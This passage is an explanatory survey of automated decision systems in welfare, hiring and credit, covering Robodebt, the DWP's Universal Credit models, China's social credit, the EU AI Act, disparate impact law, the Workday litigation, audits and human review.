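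The government resigned in January 2021. It offered each recognized victim at least 30,000 euros, promised more to those with greater losses and canceled many of the victims' debts. About 69,000 parents had applied by the deadline at the start of 2024, and by 2025 the authorities had recognized roughly 40,000 as victims. Many were still waiting for full compensation. The redress will cost taxpayers billions of euros, although the state had hoped to recover money from fraudsters.

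### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their annual income in tax records, without using machine learning. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, which tax records didn't show, so the program divided the annual figure by 26.

Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 over 13 fortnights of the year and claims benefits in the other 13, when she earns nothing. In this simplified example, the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100 in that fortnight.

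| Per fortnight | In work | Out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings according to the program | A$500 | A$500 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | None claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit due according to the program | None claimed | A$400 |

The program calculates that the agency overpaid her by A$200 in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of A$2,600, when in fact she owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage, but it produces false debts for people who claim only when they are out of work.

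Staff had previously treated discrepancies like this as a reason to investigate, and could ask employers for details. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, often with payslips several years old. If they didn't, the agency could treat the average as their real income. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

In its 2015 budget, the government predicted that the package containing the scheme would save A$1.7 billion over five years. False debts counted toward that target as long as people paid them. The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt based only on averaged income was unlawful. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion unlawfully from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The government refunded that money and added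 A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that income averaging might not comply with the law. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled about the scheme, which he denies. It also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves while the government was pursuing them for debts.

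None of this required any difference between protected groups. If two ethnic groups had the same mix of steady and irregular workers, averaging would produce false debts at the same rate in both. An auditor would find equal selection rates, error rates and precision, although hundreds of thousands of people had received demands for money they might not owe. The scheme did treat irregular workers worse than steady ones, but a rule requiring equal error rates for both could be met by inventing debts for steady workers too. The remedy was to check what people had earned each fortnight before demanding money.

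### Britain's advances model

New Universal Credit claimants can ask for a repayable advance to cover their costs until the first payment arrives. Applicants used to have to attend a meeting first. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that after the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) moved applications online, people made an estimated 100,000 fraudulent requests worth £98 million to £147 million in about 18 months. The department responded with several new controls, including a model that scores each request and sends the riskiest to an official.

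The Department for Work and Pensions' fairness assessment *Universal Credit Advances Model*, published in July 2025, covers requests for advances from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how often the model flagged each group's requests and how often officials then refused the flagged requests. The department treats a flag as correct if officials refused the request. The results are ratios, so 2 means twice as likely as in the comparison group. The last column is a calculation that assumes 20 percent of flags in each comparison group were correct.

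| Group | Comparison group | Flagged | Flag correct | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.3 |
| Ages 16–24 | Ages 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1.6 |
| Ages 55–65 | Ages 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 3.1 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.4 |

The department considers a result good if the two published ratios are both above 1 or both below 1. This is a poor test of fairness. The result for couples passes because both ratios are below 1, even though a flag against a couple was only about a quarter as likely to be correct as one against a single person. If the 20 percent assumption is right, the model wrongly flagged couples about as often as single people, although it flagged couples less often overall.

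The nationality results raise the same problem as the COMPAS dispute. The model's precision was about equal for UK and non-UK nationals, meaning that flags against each group were about equally likely to be correct. But because the model flagged non-UK nationals more than twice as often, they were also more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. The difference for people aged 55 to 65 is harder to defend, because the model flagged them much more often and its flags were correct less often. The department admits that the model is not working as well as it should for some age groups.

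Age was the only protected characteristic the department tested, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional questions about race, disability and other characteristics. It also tested nationality, which it said was not a protected characteristic. That seems wrong, because the Equality Act 2010 defines race to include nationality. In evidence that Trendall quotes, Amnesty International warned that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier internal analysis found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

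The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked into the concerns about nationality. According to the IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), classified information from the department satisfied the watchdog that the model did not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. The IMA took no further action. Its finding rules out one direct form of discrimination, but other inputs can still act as proxies, and the disparity in flags remains.

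The department has a serious defense. It says that without risk-based checks it would have to ignore fraud or make every applicant prove everything before receiving an advance. An official always makes the decision, without seeing the score or knowing that the model made the referral. Officials also receive some low-risk requests, so they can't assume that every case is suspicious. The Dutch tax authority had no comparable protection against officials simply trusting a flag. The department's model is about three times as good as random selection at finding fraud, and flagged applicants who were approved waited a median of one extra day.

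These safeguards don't show that the model is worth keeping. Trendall reports that the model directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 refused requests, and that the department's other controls prevented much more fraud. The department did not say whether the savings covered the model's cost. The figure for delays also leaves out honest applicants whom an official refused by mistake. The assessment counts those refusals as correct flags, so it can't show how often they happen.

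The department promised to retrain the model. In July 2026 it wrote to members of Parliament about a new assessment of the model's effectiveness, so the 2024–25 results may no longer describe how the model performs.

### Choosing which British claims to review

The Department for Work and Pensions also reviews existing Universal Credit claims. By March 2025 it had reviewed 1.15 million and saved an estimated £581 million, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. The department's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) reports that 21 percent of the reviewed claims were incorrect, including some where the claimant had received too little. About 900,000 people with correct claims therefore went through a review.

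In November 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was running limited live tests of a model that chooses Universal Credit claims for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that researchers worry about bias and transparency, and that the department says staff will make all the decisions. A month earlier, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a minister had said that the department did not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That can be true despite the tests, because the department does not call these reviews fraud investigations. But the minister had been asked how many claims AI had referred and how the results differed between protected groups, and gave no figures for either.

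A good model could spare some honest claimants a review. If it doubled the share of reviews that found an error, the department could find the same number of errors with half as many reviews. But the savings target for the reviews has risen from £2 billion by 2026–27 to £13.6 billion by March 2030, so the department may use a better model to find more errors instead of to review fewer people.

A benefits review can be a heavy burden even if it ends well. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) reports that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) repeatedly reviewed one woman's claim despite knowing about her history of suicidal thoughts. One case can't show how common such harm is, and nothing suggests that a model selected her. For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (2026), Bennett, Meers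 and Tomlinson interviewed 22 claimants who had been through a review and concluded that their accounts raised significant questions about whether the process could remain fair.

### Social credit in China

The Chinese State Council's 2014 plan for a "social credit system" covered many separate projects, including loan records, business licensing, food safety and the enforcement of court judgments. Vincent Brussee's *Social Credit* (2023) describes a fragmented system that relies much more on ordinary databases and paperwork than on AI. The government does not give every citizen a single score based on everything they do, although many people outside China believe it does.

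The popular picture of China's social credit system mixes up several real programs. Sesame Credit, a private product of Ant Group, gives users who opt in a score from 350 to 950 and rewards high scores with benefits such as deposit-free rentals. Some cities have also tried points schemes. Rongcheng, in eastern China, started residents at 1,000 points, then added points for good deeds such as volunteering and deducted them for offenses such as traffic violations. It later made participation voluntary.

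The system's harshest effects on individuals come from a blacklist, which doesn't need a score. Chinese courts list people who have failed to obey a judgment, usually an order to pay a debt. They can bar these people from flying, taking high-speed trains, staying in expensive hotels or sending their children to costly private schools. By the end of 2018, officials had blocked about 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets. About 8.5 million people were on the list in late 2023.

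The blacklist has a defensible purpose. Creditors who win in court often can't collect their money, and debtors who can afford luxuries should probably pay. But the restrictions also affect debtors' children, and a court can use them against a critic. In 2017 the journalist Liu Hu found he couldn't buy a plane ticket because a court had blacklisted him after he lost a defamation case.

Chinese officials have recognized some of these problems. In December 2020, the State Council issued guidance telling agencies to punish people only where laws or regulations allow it, and the government has since published national lists of permitted records and penalties. A further set of 23 measures in March 2025 again created no national score for citizens. Better rules may restrain local officials, but they don't give someone like Liu an independent court to challenge the state in.

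Social credit systems appear to have high public support in China. In *China's social credit systems and public opinion* (2019), Genia Kostka surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users and found that 80 percent approved of the systems and 1 percent disapproved, though some respondents may have hesitated to criticize the government. In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (2022), Xu, Kostka and Cao found that students became less supportive when they learned how the state could use such systems for repression.

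### What the EU's ban covers

The EU's AI Act has prohibited some forms of social scoring since February 2025. Article 5 covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behavior or on their known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. The resulting score must also lead to bad treatment of one of two kinds:

- treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from
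- treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the person's behavior

The ban applies to companies as well as governments. A city that used AI to score residents on their traffic offenses and then moved low scorers down the waiting list for public housing would probably break the ban. A bank that used repayment records to decide on a loan generally would not, because those records are relevant to the decision.

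The European Union's ban on social scoring covers some fraud detection but not all of it. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission gives an example of a banned practice in which a welfare agency estimates the risk of fraud from facts with no apparent connection to it, such as a spouse's nationality or whether a household has an internet connection. The ban might therefore have covered the Dutch childcare model, which used nationality and exposed parents to grossly disproportionate demands. But an agency can score everyone who claims a benefit if it uses relevant data and treats people proportionately.

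The ban is also limited to AI, which the Act defines as software that infers how to produce its output. Most of China's court blacklist would probably fall outside that definition. So would Robodebt, because dividing a year's income by 26 involves no inference.

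## What law, audits and appeals can correct

The EU's ban on social scoring leaves most automated decision systems lawful. If one of these systems wrongly refuses someone, that person usually has to rely on discrimination law, an audit, a human reviewer or an appeal, each of which catches only some kinds of error.

### How a disparate impact claim works

A US job applicant can win a disparate impact case without proving that anyone meant to discriminate. Under the Civil Rights Act, the applicant must first identify a specific hiring practice and show that it causes a disparity between groups. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it relates to the job and that the business needs it. The applicant can still win if the employer refuses to adopt a proposed alternative that would serve it equally well with less disparity.

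Suppose a warehouse's hiring software rejects people with gaps in their work history, and 60 percent of men but only 42 percent of women pass. The women's rate is 0.7 times the men's, and federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a disparity. The warehouse then has to show that gaps predict poor work. If it can, a rejected woman might still propose a practical test that finds equally good workers but passes 58 percent of men and 52 percent of women, a ratio of about 0.9.

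The law thus uses selection rates to decide when an employer must give an explanation, and the employer must then explain how its selection criteria relate to the job. An employer whose software accurately predicted something irrelevant to the job would lose at this second step.

The warehouse can't give women a lower passing score. The 1991 law that stopped the US Employment Service from ranking applicants within their own ethnic group also forbids different cutoffs by race or sex in employment tests. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had thrown out a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had scored high enough. The city had treated the successful candidates differently because of race, and it lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact case. Replacing a test before anyone takes it is safer, because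 the new test applies to everyone. Courts haven't settled how far a developer may go in choosing a model based on its effects on particular groups.

### One vendor and hundreds of employers

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software, and all of them rejected him. The trade publication HR Dive reports that some rejections arrived immediately or in the middle of the night, which led him to infer that software had made them. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

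Suing the vendor lets a court examine the same software across many employers at once. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let applicants aged 40 and over join the age discrimination claim against Workday. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) treats the use of Workday's recommendations as a single policy. All the applicants share the question of whether that policy disadvantages older people, even if some employers relied on the software more than others.

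Two federal appeals courts have held that only employees, not job applicants, can bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination law. Judge Lin ruled in March 2026 that applicants can bring them too, HR Dive reports. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling before the case ends, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

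Lin's ruling of June 22, 2026 extended the case further. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that California's employment discrimination law can apply to what Workday does at its California headquarters, wherever the applicants live. A vendor that acts for employers can also be directly liable for its part in the screening, so the plaintiffs don't have to prove a case against each employer first. Lin let one applicant make the proxy claim that the software penalized signs of illness, such as medical leave. She rejected two other claims because the plaintiffs had added them without permission.

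No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminates. The company calls the claims false and says that its tools consider only qualifications and that employers make the decisions, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

The plaintiffs may struggle to get the evidence they need. In May 2026 another judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday also did not have to produce its customers' applicant records, because it has no legal right to demand them from those customers. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, advise companies to run such tests under their lawyers' direction to keep them confidential. That is sensible for a company,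 but it means the best evidence of bias may never reach the people it concerns.

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age claim, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to reject the proposed class actions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data contained no ages. It also says that applicants reported the same silence or rejection from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair objection to inferring bias from rejections alone. Comparing how older and younger applicants fared at the two sets of employers would be a better test, but it would require the missing ages. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

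### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes the order as government-wide. The Justice Department dropped disparate impact from its rules for organizations that receive federal money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed it from its lending rules, effective July 21, 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The Transportation, Education and Health departments made similar changes that summer. In October, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

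The administration argues that companies can avoid liability for unequal results only by making decisions based on race. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission gave this reason for abandoning such cases. The worry is reasonable, because a quota may be cheaper than proving that a hiring test works. But companies can often reduce a disparity by correcting a poor choice of what their model predicts. In the US hospital study, predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of selected patients, and neither model used race. The law also lets an employer keep a test with unequal results if the test is necessary and no better alternative exists.

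Agencies can't repeal statutes, so the effects of the retreat vary. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and private suits such as Mobley's can continue. Mortgage lenders still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, but Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts larger effects on credit cards, car loans and personal loans. Civil rights groups are challenging the lending rule in court.

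The loss is greatest for people who deal with schools, hospitals and welfare offices that receive federal money. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue these institutions for disparate impact under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers them. That left complaints to the agencies as the main federal route for challenging software that unintentionally disadvantaged a racial group, and the agencies have now largely closed it.

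### What the states require

Many states still recognize disparate impact. New Jersey adopted rules on it in 2025, as Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* notes. California's employment discrimination law has explicitly covered automated systems since October 2025, and Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect since January 2026.

Colorado has moved the other way. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take care to prevent discrimination and to assess their systems' impact. Technology companies warned that the costs would keep them out of the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) joined the suit, arguing that a duty to prevent unintended disparities violated the constitutional guarantee of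 equal protection. In May the legislature replaced the law before it took effect, so nobody knows whether it would have reduced discrimination or driven useful systems away.

The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a court delays it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), companies must tell people when software will materially influence a decision on matters such as a job, a loan or public benefits. If the decision goes against the person, the company has 30 days to explain the software's role. The person can then correct false data and ask for a human review, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

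These rights would help someone whose file contained the wrong salary more than someone with an accurate file and a badly designed score, because the law gives no right to correct scores or predictions. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. It also excludes some uses of software for fraud prevention, so it might not cover some systems like those that caused the worst harm in the Netherlands.

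### European limits on automated decisions

European discrimination law reaches further than American law in some respects. Sargeant and Magnusson (2025) explain in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* that direct discrimination in Britain requires no intent, and that deleting a protected attribute is no defense if the system uses an exact substitute, such as pregnancy for sex. EU law treats exact substitutes the same way. The law can also forbid the use of real differences. Since 2012, European insurers have been unable to charge men and women different premiums, even where their risks differ. But a lender that refused people for owning Android phones would not break British discrimination law on that ground alone, because neither phone choice nor poverty is a protected characteristic.

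The EU's General Data Protection Regulation adds a right that doesn't depend on group membership. It restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. An institution may use such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law allows them or the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision.

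An institution could try to avoid the EU's restriction on automated decisions by having an official sign each one. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, by ruling that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. In 2025 the court ruled that people are entitled to an understandable account of how a company used their data, and that handing over a mathematical formula is not enough.

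Data protection law can also make it harder to check for bias, as in the Dutch student finance case, because it generally prohibits processing data on ethnicity or health. The EU's AI Act allows an exception for finding and correcting bias in high-risk systems. Developers can use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and they must restrict access to it and delete it afterward. The exception does not help an agency whose claimants skip questions about ethnicity, as happened in Britain.

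The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Developers of these systems will have to manage risks, check their data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. Public bodies will have to assess the effect on people's rights before they use such a system. For most of the listed uses, developers will check their own compliance. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties, like the ban on social scoring, apply only to AI, so they would not cover a scheme such as Robodebt.

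### New York City's hiring audits

New York City began enforcing an audit law for hiring software in July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool must have had it tested by an independent auditor within the previous year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and each racial group that the tool selects, then divides each share by the highest in its category. The auditor also does this for combinations of sex and race, which can reveal some differences between subgroups that don't show up in overall averages.

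The law doesn't require tests for age or disability bias, or for whether the tool can identify good workers. It also sets no passing mark. Pooling data from several employers can hide disparities at each one. Suppose one employer's tool selects 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women, and another's selects 25 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. A pooled audit would report equal selection rates, 75 of 200 for each sex.

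For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Outsiders can't tell whether the employers that posted neither broke the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgment or count for more than any other factor, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do.

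The city has done little to check whether employers comply. A 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the department responsible for enforcement had received only two complaints in two years. The department had checked 32 companies and identified one violation, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. An employer with a poor result therefore has good reason to hide it, since publishing it could invite a discrimination suit and hiding it will probably go unpunished.

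Some critics fear that audit laws entrench whichever measure the legislature chooses. New York's experience partly supports this concern, because an audit industry there now calculates one ratio. Requiring several measures, along with evidence that a tool predicts who will do good work, would reduce the problem. Regulators could also inspect tools without waiting for complaints, since applicants may not know that software rejected them.

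### Whether human reviewers catch mistakes

Laws often rely on a person to correct the software, but experiments suggest that people do this poorly. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked online participants to predict whether defendants would reoffend or miss court. Participants who saw a risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone. The scores also pushed their estimates up for Black defendants and down for white ones.

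Professionals who review a program's advice can fail to correct its discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,400 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. The participants were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory program as from one designed to be fair, so giving them the final choice did not prevent discrimination.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants, and found no sign that people deferred more to an algorithm than to a human expert who gave the same advice. The problem may therefore not be a special faith in computers, and an office that replaced its software with a human expert might see just as much deference.

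Reviewers did better in one real system. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault caused a child welfare tool to show some hotline workers the wrong risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, although they did not know about the fault. They could base their decisions on what callers had told them and on families' records. Participants in an experiment that provides only a score and a few lines of text do not have this information.

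Colorado's new law requires that the reviewer have authority to change the decision, consider the original evidence and not simply defer to the software. But a regulator can't tell whether reviewers are deferring from how often they overturn decisions. If they overturn 2 percent, the software may be very accurate, or the reviewers may be approving most decisions without checking them. An institution could find out by adding cases with deliberately wrong recommendations and counting how many the reviewers catch.

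### The Arkansas home-care algorithm

In 2016 Arkansas began using software instead of nurses to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received. This was the system in which an assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems. The software cut the care of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32. Colin Lecher described her case in The Verge's *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018).

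The state switched to a formula for consistency, because nurses could treat similar people differently. Some people gained hours of care, but those who lost hours could not find out why, and Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on their behalf.

The lawsuit gave the lawyers access to the method. They learned that slightly different answers to a few questions could reduce someone's care by dozens of hours a month, and that the vendor's software handled diabetes incorrectly. The proceedings also revealed that the software had miscoded cerebral palsy, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people and in most cases reduced their hours.

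An ordinary appeal would probably have missed these errors. A hearing officer who compared Dobbs's answers with the software's result would have seen that she got the same result as everyone else with the same answers. A list of the factors behind her result might not have helped either, because it would not have shown that the program had not counted her condition properly. To find that kind of mistake, someone has to compare the code with the policy or look at many cases together.

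In 2018 a judge stopped the state from using the method because officials had adopted it without giving the public proper notice and a chance to comment. The ruling did not decide how much care anyone needed, and the state later introduced a different assessment. Still, the case corrected a mistake for people who had never appealed. A legal aid office had to litigate for about two years to get this result, and some people went without care during that time.

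### When affected people can refuse

Affected people can also try to change a system before it does harm. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues tested this in *WeBuildAI* (2019) with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that delivers surplus food. Donors, volunteers, recipient organizations and staff each built a model of how they would weigh considerations such as need and travel distance. Each model's choice then counted as a vote on where a donation should go. The researchers found that this made the distribution fairer and exposed inconsistencies in the staff's own decisions. The charity wanted participants to shape the goal, whereas Amsterdam's Participation Council could only advise on a goal the city had already chosen.

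Where an institution is less willing to make corrections, people have needed a court or a public protest. Dutch campaigners and a trade union challenged SyRI, a government system that combined personal data to identify people who might commit fraud. The government had used it in poor neighborhoods. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked.

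The same year, England canceled school exams during the pandemic and used a statistical model to standardize teachers' grades. The model relied heavily on each school's past results and lowered nearly 40 percent of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed. Students protested, and the government abandoned the model four days after publishing the results. But reverting to teachers' grades raised the share of top grades from about a quarter to well over a third. This made that year's grades harder to compare with other years' and created a new unfairness for universities and later applicants to deal with.

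Giving affected people a veto could also block systems that would help them, especially if the people who would gain most aren't consulted. Residents who qualify for welfare but have never applied can't easily join a claimants' council to support software that would find them. The case for a veto is stronger when a system investigates or penalizes the people consulted, because they bear most of the harm if it is wrong.
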